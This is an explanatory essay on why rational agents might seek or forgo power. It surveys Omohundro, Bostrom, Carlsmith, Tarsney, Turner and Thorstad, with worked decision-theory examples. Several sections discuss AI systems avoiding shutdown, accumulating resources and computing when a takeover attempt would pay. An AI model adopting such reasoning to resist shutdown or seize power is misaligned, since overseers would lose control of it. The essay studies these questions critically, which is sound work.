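# When rational agents give up options or decline to accumulate power

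## The claim that options and power help almost any goal

Rational agents sometimes give up options or decline power they could have had. An agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company, a government, or perhaps a computer program. This behaviour is puzzling because more choices, and more means of carrying them out, seem useful whatever the goal. For example, a commander might land an army on a hostile coast and then burn his own ships. He has lost his fleet and can now only fight, when he could otherwise have sailed home. He could have given every order now open to him without burning the ships, so it is hard to see what he gained.

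A commander who burns his ships may gain a good deal. His soldiers may fight harder because they have no way home, and defenders who see the smoke may conclude that his army won't leave. Both effects could improve his odds of winning. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar case in which a house buyer arranges to owe a penalty if he pays more than a set price. Burning the ships helps only by changing what other people expect and do, so it would be a waste on an empty coast with no army to motivate and no enemy to discourage.

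On one view, an agent will usually do better with more options and more power, whatever its final goals, so a rational agent will tend to accumulate both. Cases in which rational agents give up options or decline power seem to contradict this view.

### Goals, options, lotteries and power

A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues as a means. If a woman buys a train ticket to see her brother, the visit is her final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. Some instrumental goals are *convergent*, meaning they are useful for a very wide range of final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill one out, but filing is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would get in the way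 of many other plans.

An *option* is a course of action that an agent could take, now or later, and a *choice set* is all the options open to the agent at a given time. On a free Saturday morning, a woman might swim, stay in with a book, or catch the 10:15 train to the coast. Once the train leaves, her choice set has one fewer option, even though she has done nothing.

Few options have a certain result. In decision theory, a *lottery* is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A picnic on a day with a 30 per cent chance of rain is a lottery between a dry picnic and a wet one. The *expected utility* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a person values a dry picnic at 10 and a wet one at 2, the picnic has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and she should prefer it to a museum visit that is certain to be worth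 6. In the standard model, a rational agent always picks an option with the highest expected utility. The model places no restriction on what the agent values, so it also applies to someone who prefers wet picnics.

*Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of lotteries over outcomes. This definition follows *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), which gives several exact versions. In the simplest, position A gives more power than position B when every lottery reachable from B is also reachable from A, and at least one lottery is reachable only from A. For example, a villager who depends on one bus a day gains power when someone gives her a car, because she can still take the bus and can now also get to a hospital at night.

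Much of what people ordinarily want as a means counts as power on this definition. Survival usually does, because a dead agent can reach only one lottery, whatever happens without it, and a living agent can usually reach that lottery too by doing nothing. Free information also widens the range, since an agent who learns something can always act as if it had not. Money is similar, though Tarsney concedes that it takes some idealization to suppose that money helps with any end at all.

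An agent can have power without having power over anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them proposed. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and nobody loses by it. *Near-absolute power*, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, is more realistic. But when people want different things and will not defer, one agent's power tends to come at another's expense.

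### From the chess robot to "other things equal"

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put the claim at the centre of the debate about artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to protect themselves, guard their goals against change, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these drives, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

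Omohundro's running example was a robot that wants only to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short presentation from March 2008, argues that such a robot would resist being switched off, because it could not play while off. It would also want space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces each drive to one line, and the line about resources includes an important condition. A system that aims to play good chess should try to get more resources if having them helps it play better.

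Omohundro knew of exceptions from the start. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict rewrites its own goals so that it values retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retribution leaves it worse off, and then lets its opponent see the change. This gives the agent a deterrent, but it requires changing the goals the agent was supposed to protect. Omohundro listed this among the "odd cases" and did not pursue it further.

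In 2012, Bostrom turned the drives into a general thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. A modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then acquire resources indefinitely to keep checking that there really are 32, provided, Bostrom adds, that acquiring more has no relevant downside for the agent.

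Bostrom also allowed more exceptions than his reputation suggests. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Similarly, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. An agent that wants partners to trust it may adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal. Bostrom also thought that when several agents of similar strength compete, strategic considerations might qualify the entire claim in ways that nobody yet understood well.

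The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", so an agent with objectives will generally have incentives, "other things equal", to gain and keep it. He suggests that one way to think of power is as the number of options an agent has, since a larger set of options is more likely to include something the agent prefers. He wonders whether "options-seeking" would be a less misleading term than "power-seeking".

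The claim has exceptions because it assumes that other things are equal. If two situations differ only in how much power an agent holds, it is hard to see why the agent would want less. Real choices usually differ in other ways too. Gaining power takes time and money, and a longer list of options takes longer to examine. The agent may also expect to choose badly from that list later, and other people may notice what it has acquired and respond. Carlsmith illustrates the role of effort with two ways of getting a billion dollars. The money is equally useful either way, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, while for most people it makes little sense to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company.

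In a 2025 essay on when AI power-seeking should worry people, Carlsmith admitted that he had earlier left the idea "too amorphous". He argued that it is not enough to show that an agent has some incentive to seek power; one must also consider everything else it cares about and everything else it could do. He gives the example of an employee deciding whether to hack into her company's payment system. Her decision depends on much more than whether she could use the money: how likely she is to succeed, how bad failure would be for her, how she feels about what she would have to do, and how content she is with the honest alternative.

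### Three claims in one

The popular version of the idea combines three claims: that an extra option never makes an agent worse off, that power helps with most final goals, and that capable agents will in fact pursue power. Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others.

The claim about options is universal, so a single good counterexample refutes it. The commander who burns his ships is one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow adds that choosing among more options takes more effort, and that having more options than everyone else can breed resentment. Defenders can rescue the claim by adding conditions, and it can be proved for an ideal agent who acts alone and chooses without effort. But neither the counterexamples nor the added conditions have much bearing on whether power is useful for most goals, since "most" allows exceptions. The commander's ships, for example, were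 presumably a source of power to him during the rest of his career.

Harmlessness is also a much weaker property than usefulness. Gallow observes that if power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, its value follows from the definition. Costless birthday candles would be valuable in the same uninteresting way, and nobody would predict an army of robots with candles on that basis. Tarsney, whose own results are mathematically elementary, has a fair answer. An agent that strictly prefers the wider range of lotteries will give something up or take some risk to get it, which is a fact about how the agent behaves, though the definition doesn't determine how much it will give up or risk. Tarsney also accepts that most real choices remove some possibilities and add others, so often neither position counts as more powerful.

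Bostrom's critics have objected most strongly to his step from the claim that power is useful to the prediction that agents will seek it. He takes this step within one sentence, using the word "implying". Gallow replies that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because he would rather have the time. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow would presumably accept a billion dollars if getting it took no time, whereas Thorstad would still refuse to rob the bank if doing so became much easier, because robbery conflicts with his other values. Neither denies that money is useful. The argument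 that advanced AI endangers humanity requires an even stronger prediction, that AI will seek enough power to leave everyone else with none, and Thorstad insists that this prediction needs its own argument.

The prediction can fail even when gaining power would be worthwhile and the agent has no moral objection to it. Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid and plans cleverly but never considers plans that involve gaining power. He doubts that this limitation would be easy to produce and maintain, but he allows that it is possible, so he treats the link between capable planning and power-seeking as an empirical matter. The prediction could also come true for reasons other than power's usefulness. Carlsmith notes that a system might come to want power for its own sake if having power went along with good performance during training.

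### Tactical and deep exceptions

A *tactical exception* is a case in which an agent gives up power now because it expects to have more later. For example, a commander might burn his ships to conquer a province that he will then govern. Anyone who predicted that he would seek power would be wrong only about his method.

A *deep exception* is a case in which it is rational for an agent to give up or decline power even though the agent does not expect to have more power later as a result. Tarsney says that pursuing power in the present human world usually carries great risks and rules out some desirable things, such as "a quiet, carefree, private life". A minister who resigns to live that way is a deep exception if she does not plan to return and is not mistaken about what she will enjoy.

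Some deep exceptions are easy to construct. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an early reference entry on Omohundro's idea, mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such an agent would unsurprisingly avoid accumulating resources, and the claim about usefulness covers only most goals. Gallow gives a more telling example, an agent whose sole aim is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. This goal doesn't rule out seeking power, but hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would only delay the milk.

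The agent's reasons determine which kind of exception a case is, so the same act can be either. Suppose the commander burned his ships to relieve a besieged town, and meant to lay down his command and farm there once the siege was over. He then gave up his retreat without expecting greater power afterwards. On Tarsney's simplest definition, burning the ships did not clearly increase his power. It improved his odds of winning, which a sceptic could call a gain in power, but it also put every outcome that involved sailing home out of reach.

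## Why an extra option cannot hurt an ideal agent acting alone

An extra option cannot hurt an agent who chooses perfectly, without spending time or effort, and with nobody else around to respond. Such an agent can ignore any option it doesn't want. Extra options can hurt in other situations, as the commander who burns his ships shows.

### The subset argument

The woman in the earlier example values a picnic at 7.6, allowing for the chance of rain, and a museum visit at 6, so she chooses the picnic. A friend then offers her a free cinema ticket. If the film is worth 5 to her, she still chooses the picnic and is as well off as before. If it is worth 9, she goes to the cinema and gains 1.4. However bad the film is, she can still choose the picnic, so the ticket cannot reduce her expected value below 7.6.

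The general proof is just as short. Let A be a choice set and let B be a larger one that contains everything in A. Then

max over B of u ≥ max over A of u,

where u is the expected utility of an option. The best member of A also belongs to B, so the best member of B is at least as good. The gain is zero unless the newcomer beats the old favourite. By the same reasoning, losing the museum would cost the woman nothing, because she was not going there.

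The argument also covers choices spread over time, because the agent can treat each complete plan, such as "start with the picnic and move to the museum if it rains", as a single option.

### Free information

Learning something before choosing works like gaining an option. The woman's picnic is worth 10 if dry and 2 if wet, with a 30 per cent chance of rain, and the museum is worth 6. If she can check a perfect forecast for free, she will picnic on dry days and visit the museum on wet ones, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The forecast is worth 1.2 to her, because without it her best choice is the picnic, with an expected utility of 7.6.

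A less reliable forecast is worth less. If it is right 80 per cent of the time in either kind of weather, following it gives her 8.0. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, the picnic is still the better choice after a forecast of rain, at about 6.9 against 6, so she ignores the forecast and gets 7.6, the same as without it.

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in the 1960s. As Tarsney puts it, free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. In symbols, if a stands for an action and s for what the agent might learn,

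E over s of [max over a of E(u | a, s)] ≥ max over a of E(u | a).

The left side is the agent's expected utility if it learns s before choosing, and the right side is its expected utility if it chooses without learning s. The left side cannot be smaller, because the agent could decide in advance to take the same action whatever it learned. With a forecast, the woman can still plan to picnic whatever it predicts, but she can also plan to picnic only if it predicts dry weather. The plans she has without the forecast are a subset of the plans she has with it, so Good's theorem is the subset argument applied to plans.

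### Agents with unknown goals

The woman's preferences were known, but predictions about power-seeking concern agents whose goals nobody knows. Tarsney built his framework for that case. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face, and each strategy produces one lottery over outcomes. The agent's power is the set of lotteries its available strategies can produce.

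Tarsney represents ignorance about goals with a *random agent*, an expected utility maximizer whose utilities come from a random draw. The draw must meet three conditions:

- It favours no outcome over any other, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes leaves the probability unchanged.
- It gives every region of possible utilities some chance.
- It has zero probability of producing an agent that values all outcomes exactly alike, since such an agent would have no goals.

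Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems get their goals from anything like this draw.

His Proposition 1 concerns *inclusion*, his simplest sense of greater power, in which one position offers everything another does and more. Suppose one travel voucher is good for the coast or the mountains, and a second is good for the coast, the mountains or the city. A random agent is more likely than not, but not certain, to take the second voucher. If the agent never values two destinations equally, the city is its favourite with probability 1/3, and it then takes the second voucher. Otherwise the vouchers are equally good and it picks one at random. It therefore takes the second voucher with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

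The general proof has two parts. The subset argument shows that no agent strictly prefers the smaller set, and the second part shows that some agents strictly prefer the larger one. Because agents can randomize between strategies, each set contains every mixture of its own lotteries. For any lottery that only the larger set contains, a standard theorem of geometry then guarantees a utility function that ranks it above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions give the same ranking, and the draw gives these nearby functions together a positive probability.

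Proposition 2 concerns *interiority*, where the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose the winner of a prize draw has a 40 per cent chance of going to the coast and a 30 per cent chance each of going to the mountains or the city. In a better position, she can also move up to ten percentage points of probability from any destination to any other. Unless she likes all three places equally, she can make a place she prefers more likely. A random agent therefore chooses the better position with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may give an agent this kind of advantage.

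The two propositions also differ in which agents they predict will accept a risk to reach a better position. Suppose the winner values the coast at 1, the mountains at 0.5 and the city at 0. The original draw is worth 0.55 to her and the better position 0.65, so she would accept up to about a 15 per cent risk of getting the city to reach the better position. With interiority, every agent that has any preferences would accept some small risk of this kind, whereas with inclusion only some agents would. For example, a traveller whose favourite is the coast would accept no risk of a worse outcome to exchange the first voucher for the second. No agent in the framework would give up anything of value to move to the smaller set.

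Tarsney notes that Proposition 2's prediction would no longer be certain if agents could care about their own actions as well as outcomes. Some might then dislike seeking power enough to refuse the better position.

### Counting reward functions

Inclusion and interiority rarely hold in practice. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves results that cover more cases. It uses the mathematics of reinforcement learning, a way of training programs with numerical rewards. In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects the most reward over time, where a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

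They measure power differently from Tarsney, as an average of how well an agent could do under many possible reward functions. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the greatest discounted total reward the agent can collect from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

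For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can instead either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

Turner and colleagues then proved that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the futures available after the first include a copy of those available after the second, with the states relabelled. The first action is then optimal for "most" reward functions. Here "most" means that if you reassign any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the first action as favour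 the second.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills the player if he goes left, but he can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so survival is optimal in four of the six. Turner and colleagues concluded from a similar count that agents maximizing their long-run average reward would tend to avoid shutdown, since shutdown is often a single state with no exit.

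An action can lead to more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. With rewards drawn as before, the move towards 3/4 is optimal only a third of the time. POWER is an average, so a few reward functions under which the agent gains a lot can raise it, whereas each reward function counts equally towards the chance that a move is optimal, however much the agent gains.

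### The Dreamland objection

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this kind of count depends on how the model divides the world into states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in forever but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

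The same trick works in Pac-Man. Suppose a player who meets the ghost can choose among ten game-over screens, which brings the number of outcomes to twelve. If the outcomes all have different utilities, a game-over screen has the highest utility in ten out of every twelve assignments. Dying is now optimal for most reward functions, although the game has hardly changed.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland's states as much alike, they are no longer counting each state separately, but the argument for shutdown avoidance relied on counting shutdown as one state among many. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this second reply, but he thinks making it means giving up the argument for shutdown avoidance.

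The best reply is to accept that raw states are the wrong things to count, and to count outcomes that an agent's goals are likely to distinguish. People mostly want AI systems to do things in the world, such as deliver parcels or cure diseases. These goals distinguish between many outcomes in which the system keeps running, but hardly at all between ways of counting sheep, so Dreamland would count as roughly one outcome and the world outside as many.

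Turner and Tadepalli provide some support for this reply. They call a training process *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect the trained agent from one set of outcomes to another. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the first room contains a key, and the player must leave the room to find a sword. If an agent stays there because the key earns more than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it leave, but only if the training method can find the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method must be able to train agents for many different tasks.

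This reply makes the count more realistic, but it also makes the conclusion depend on assumptions about what designers reward and what agents learn to value. Even a realistic count is not a probability because, as Turner and colleagues acknowledged, designers may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others, and they usually try to choose good ones.

Thorstad makes this point with a human example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the ways of reassigning these numbers would make a crime his favourite option, but he denies that he could easily have ended up with such values. An AI system trained on reasonably good data might be equally unlikely to end up with most reassignments of its values. How unlikely depends on its training and can't be determined by counting reward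 functions.

The Dreamland objection does not affect the subset argument or Tarsney's first two propositions. An agent that enters Dreamland can never return to the world outside, so neither position includes all of the other's options, and the propositions do not rank them.

### Why no complete ranking of power predicts choice

Most real choices resemble the choice between Dreamland and the outside world, in that each option opens some possibilities and closes others. A broader definition of power that could rank such options would be useful. Tarsney tries counting one position as more powerful than another when it includes a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, plus something more. This definition ranks more pairs of positions but lets us predict less.

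In his example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first lottery from going down, so going down counts as more powerful. But an agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. If the relabelled copy lies strictly inside the larger set, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

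Proposition 5 shows that no definition can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves this for three or more outcomes. Suppose, for example, that a traveller must choose between two prize draws for three destinations. In the first, she rules out one destination, and the other two each have a probability of 1/2. In the second, she picks one destination to have a probability of 3/5, and the other two have 1/5 each.

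| The traveller's utilities | Strike one out | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Coast 1, mountains 1, city 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Coast 1, mountains 0, city 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The traveller in the first row mainly wants to avoid the city, so she chooses to strike it out. The traveller in the second row wants the best possible chance of the coast, so she chooses to favour it. If the coast is worth 1 and the city 0, the two draws are equally good when the mountains are worth 1/3.

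The conditions on a random agent allow utilities to be drawn so that nearly all travellers are easy to please, or so that nearly all are hard to please. Ranking one prize draw as more powerful than the other, or treating them as equally powerful, therefore gives the wrong prediction for some permitted way of drawing utilities.

Tarsney considers a natural way to measure power with a single number, which is to take the highest probability that the agent can give each set of outcomes and average over all the sets. By this measure, striking out a destination scores 0.6875 and favouring one scores 0.65. But in a population of travellers who are nearly all hard to please, most would choose to favour a destination, which scores lower.

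Predicting such choices therefore requires knowing something about what agents want. If the utility of each destination is drawn independently from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, two thirds of travellers will choose to strike one out. Other assumptions about utilities would give other answers. Tarsney thinks that power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since almost any agent would find that position attractive.

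### What the basic result assumes

The subset argument relies on four assumptions, and each of the main exceptions drops one of them.

The first is that getting the extra option costs nothing and having it closes off nothing else. If a cinema ticket worth 9 cost the woman 2, getting it would leave her with 7, less than the 7.6 she expects from the picnic. The same applies to information. A perfect forecast is worth 1.2 to her, so she should not spend 1.5 on one.

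The second assumption is that comparing options takes no time or effort. An ideal agent finds the best option at once, whether there are three or three million. A person who spends the sunny half of the day reading film reviews is worse off, even if she then goes on the picnic she would have chosen anyway.

The third assumption is that the agent's preferences stay fixed. Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities will not change and that they will keep maximizing expected utility. A man who expects to drink too much this evening can't be certain that he will ignore a bottle in the cupboard, so it may be a bad option for him to have.

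The last assumption is that nobody else reacts to the agent's options. Tarsney's trees represent everything outside the agent's control as chance events with fixed probabilities. This works for weather, since the woman's cinema ticket doesn't make rain more likely, but not for opponents in a game, who may respond to an option even if the agent never uses it. For example, defenders who see ships waiting in the harbour may hold out longer, hoping the invaders will sail home.

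## When acquiring power costs more than it returns

An agent usually has to earn, buy or take power, and doing so uses up time, money or safety that it could have used for something else. Power can therefore be useful for almost any goal and still not be worth acquiring.

### Where accumulation stops

The *opportunity cost* of an action is the value of the best alternative the agent gives up. Suppose a woman in a remote cabin has five free afternoons before winter. She can spend each one fishing, which is worth 3 to her, or cutting a load of firewood. The first load is worth 10, because she would freeze without it, and the next four are worth 7, 4, 2 and 1. She should cut three loads and fish on the other two afternoons. That plan is worth 27, while cutting wood every afternoon is worth 24.

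Economists call the benefit and cost of one more unit the *marginal* benefit and cost. An agent should keep acquiring something while the next unit is worth more than it costs. If B(x) is the benefit of having x units and C(x) is the cost of getting them, the agent should stop where

B′(x) = C′(x),

with the dashes standing for rates of change. This works only if further units become less worthwhile, as firewood does. Half a bridge is useless, so a town deciding whether to build one must compare the whole benefit with the whole cost.

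The woman would gladly accept a fourth load as a gift, so wood is still useful to her when she stops cutting it. Her choice is a deep exception, though an ordinary one, because she doesn't expect stopping to get her more wood later.

Gallow reports hearing that a superintelligent agent would find resources and technology much less costly to acquire than people do, and so would be more willing to acquire them. He objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is assuming something about the agent's desires. Desires do determine how much an agent minds losing an hour, but ability also matters, because it affects how many hours the agent loses and what else it could do with them. A system that earns money a thousand times faster than a person may also do its other work a thousand times faster, in which case it gives up a thousand times as much other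 work as a person does for each hour it spends earning money.

### When a gamble for power pays

Some bids for power either succeed or fail outright. Let b be the agent's present position, w its position if it wins and f its position if it fails. If the probability of winning is p, the gamble is at least as good as staying put when

p × u(w) + (1 − p) × u(f) ≥ u(b).

As long as winning is better than failing, solving for p gives the lowest acceptable probability of success:

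p* = (u(b) − u(f)) / (u(w) − u(f)).

Suppose an agent holds 1 unit of resources and could try to seize more, ending up with 1,000 units if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let p* be the chance of success at which the attempt breaks even. If the agent's utility is linear, so that every unit is worth the same, p* is 1/1,000, and it should accept up to a 999 in 1,000 chance of losing everything. Now suppose its utility is u(x) = x/(1 + x), which is *concave* (each further unit adds less than the one before) and *bounded* (it never reaches 1). One unit is then worth 0.5 and 1,000 units are worth 0.999, so p* is about 0.5.

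Changing one number at a time shows what matters to each agent:

| Change to the example | p* with linear utility | p* with u(x) = x/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| The prize is 1,000,000 units | 0.000001 | 0.50 |
| The agent starts with 9 units | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| Failure leaves it with half a unit | 0.0005 | 0.25 |

A bigger prize hardly tempts the second agent, because it has little use for the extra units. Only a bounded utility function guarantees this. With u(x) = √x, which is concave but has no upper limit, p* falls from about 0.03 for the original prize to about 0.001 for a million units, so a large enough prize can justify almost any risk. The table also shows that an agent that is already doing well should be more cautious, and that lenient treatment of failure makes an attempt more attractive. Resistance by other people usually lowers the chance of winning and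 can make failure worse.

The utility of winning has to include everything that comes with it. Thorstad observes that most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing, even setting aside their poor chances. For them u(w) is lower than u(b), so p* is above 1 and no probability of success is high enough to justify trying. He argues that predictions of catastrophe depend on AI systems having very different values, such as caring so much about some goal that achieving more of it could outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Limiting how much the goal can be worth to a system makes it less likely to outweigh the harm, but it still could if the system gives the harm little weight.

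If an agent prefers winning to its present position, p* is below 1, and the agent will take an opportunity that is safe enough. This fits Tarsney's view that power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested how language models treat gambles. They offered each model a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a certain amount between 5 and 15, then estimated the certain amount that the model considered as good as the gamble. Among OpenAI's full-size models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 even more so, with very high rates of refusal. An agent whose utility in tokens was x/(1 + x) would have settled for 0.91 tokens, so the newer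 GPT models behaved much more like the linear agent.

These results are weak evidence about bids for power. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only lotteries with even odds, and they warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent. Twenty tokens is also a small prize, and a utility function that flattens out at a million units can be almost straight between 0 and 20.

### Accumulation takes time

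An agent that spends ten years building up resources has to wait ten years to use them. If it multiplies the value of a benefit by a discount factor γ for each year of delay, and its utility is linear, accumulating for T years pays only if

G × γ^T > 1,

where G is the factor by which its resources grow. With γ = 0.9, a benefit ten years away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value, so resources must grow about 2.9 times, or roughly 11 per cent a year. With γ = 0.99, growth of about 11 per cent over the whole decade is enough, and with γ = 0.5 resources must grow more than a thousandfold.

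This rule compares using everything now with using everything later. It doesn't apply to wealth that grows while the agent is using it, and it leaves out the value of anything the agent learns while waiting.

Discounting is even more restrictive when utility is bounded. The agent with 1 unit and u(x) = x/(1 + x) can get a utility of 0.5 today and could never get more than 1. A utility of 1 in seven years is worth only 0.48 to it now, so it wouldn't wait that long for any amount of resources.

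An agent can discount the future without being impatient. If it has a 10 per cent chance of being shut down each year, it should value later benefits much as an impatient agent with a yearly discount factor of γ = 0.9 would. But the risk of shutdown also gives the agent a reason to make shutdown less likely, so it may hoard less but do more to protect itself.

When γ is 0, an agent cares only about the reward in the next state. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, then in Turner and colleagues' main example, a move that opens up many later options is no more likely to be optimal than one that opens up few. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This agrees with the formula, since modest growth is enough to justify a long period of accumulation if the agent is patient.

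### Goals that can be fully satisfied

Some goals can be fully achieved. A man who wants one copy of a book and nothing else seems to have no use for more power once he has the book.

The usual argument for acquiring more power is that even an agent with a limited goal can use it to make success more certain or to protect what it has. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips keeps acquiring resources for this reason. The argument is correct in principle, because an agent that is less than certain of reaching its goal can always improve its chances. But the possible gain is limited by how much doubt remains. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that is 99 per cent sure of success can gain at most 0.01 from any amount of power.

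Suppose the paperclip agent thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that it has miscounted, and each recount halves the remaining doubt. The first recount removes 4 percentage points of doubt, and the next three remove 2, 1 and 0.5. If each recount might damage a paperclip, and that risk is as bad as 0.75 points of doubt, the agent should stop after three. If recounting has no downside, the agent never has a reason to stop. Bostrom's example therefore depends on his condition that more resources have no relevant downside.

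The threshold formula also applies to bigger gambles. Suppose an agent has a 99 per cent chance of achieving its goal now, a successful takeover would raise this to 99.9 per cent, and a failed one would ruin everything. Then p* = 0.99/0.999, so the takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above about 99.1 per cent. If the agent's present chance of achieving its goal were 50 per cent, the threshold would be about 50 per cent. A risky takeover is therefore more likely to be worthwhile when the goal is hard to achieve without it.

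The value of protection also depends on how long success must last. An agent that has to keep a vase intact for a thousand years, with a 0.1 per cent risk of breakage each year, has about a 37 per cent chance of success. Cutting the annual risk to 0.01 per cent would raise that to about 90 per cent, so the agent could rationally devote substantial resources to protection. An agent that only had to deliver the vase this afternoon would gain almost nothing from the same protection.

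An agent with a satiable goal may still be a maximizer, choosing whatever makes success most likely. A *satisficer*, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, instead carries out any plan whose expected utility is above some threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doubt that this would make a powerful system safe, because building another powerful agent to pursue the goal would also pass the threshold, and the satisficer's rule gives it no reason to prefer a more modest plan.

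### A model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also built a mathematical model of when a rational agent takes resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions require resources, use them up or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it chooses the best plan its resources allow.

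Their central idea is a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions in one region that may need resources to get started but has no permanent cost and eventually produces new resources. They give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later pay it back. A *free lunch* needs no resources at all. The model then gives three results about a region that offers a cheap lunch:

- If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the lunch needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan takes resources there.
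- If the agent is indifferent to the region and the new resources allow a better result elsewhere than it could get without them, every optimal plan takes resources there.
- If the agent cares about the region, every optimal plan still takes resources there when the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's own state could matter to it.

The last condition can be written as

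V > V₀ + Δ,

where V is the value the agent can achieve elsewhere with the region's resources, V₀ is the best it can achieve elsewhere without them, and Δ is the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. This resembles the rule for firewood, with Δ as an upper limit on what the agent could lose by disturbing the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the results with a toy universe made of bits. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent a unit of energy and destroys the bit, while switching a 0 to a 1 or back uses a unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose one such region contains two 0s, and a region it doesn't care about contains two 1s. The agent does best by burning both 1s and using the energy to switch both 0s, for a score of 2. If it left the second region alone, it could at best burn one 0 to switch the other, for a score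 of 1.

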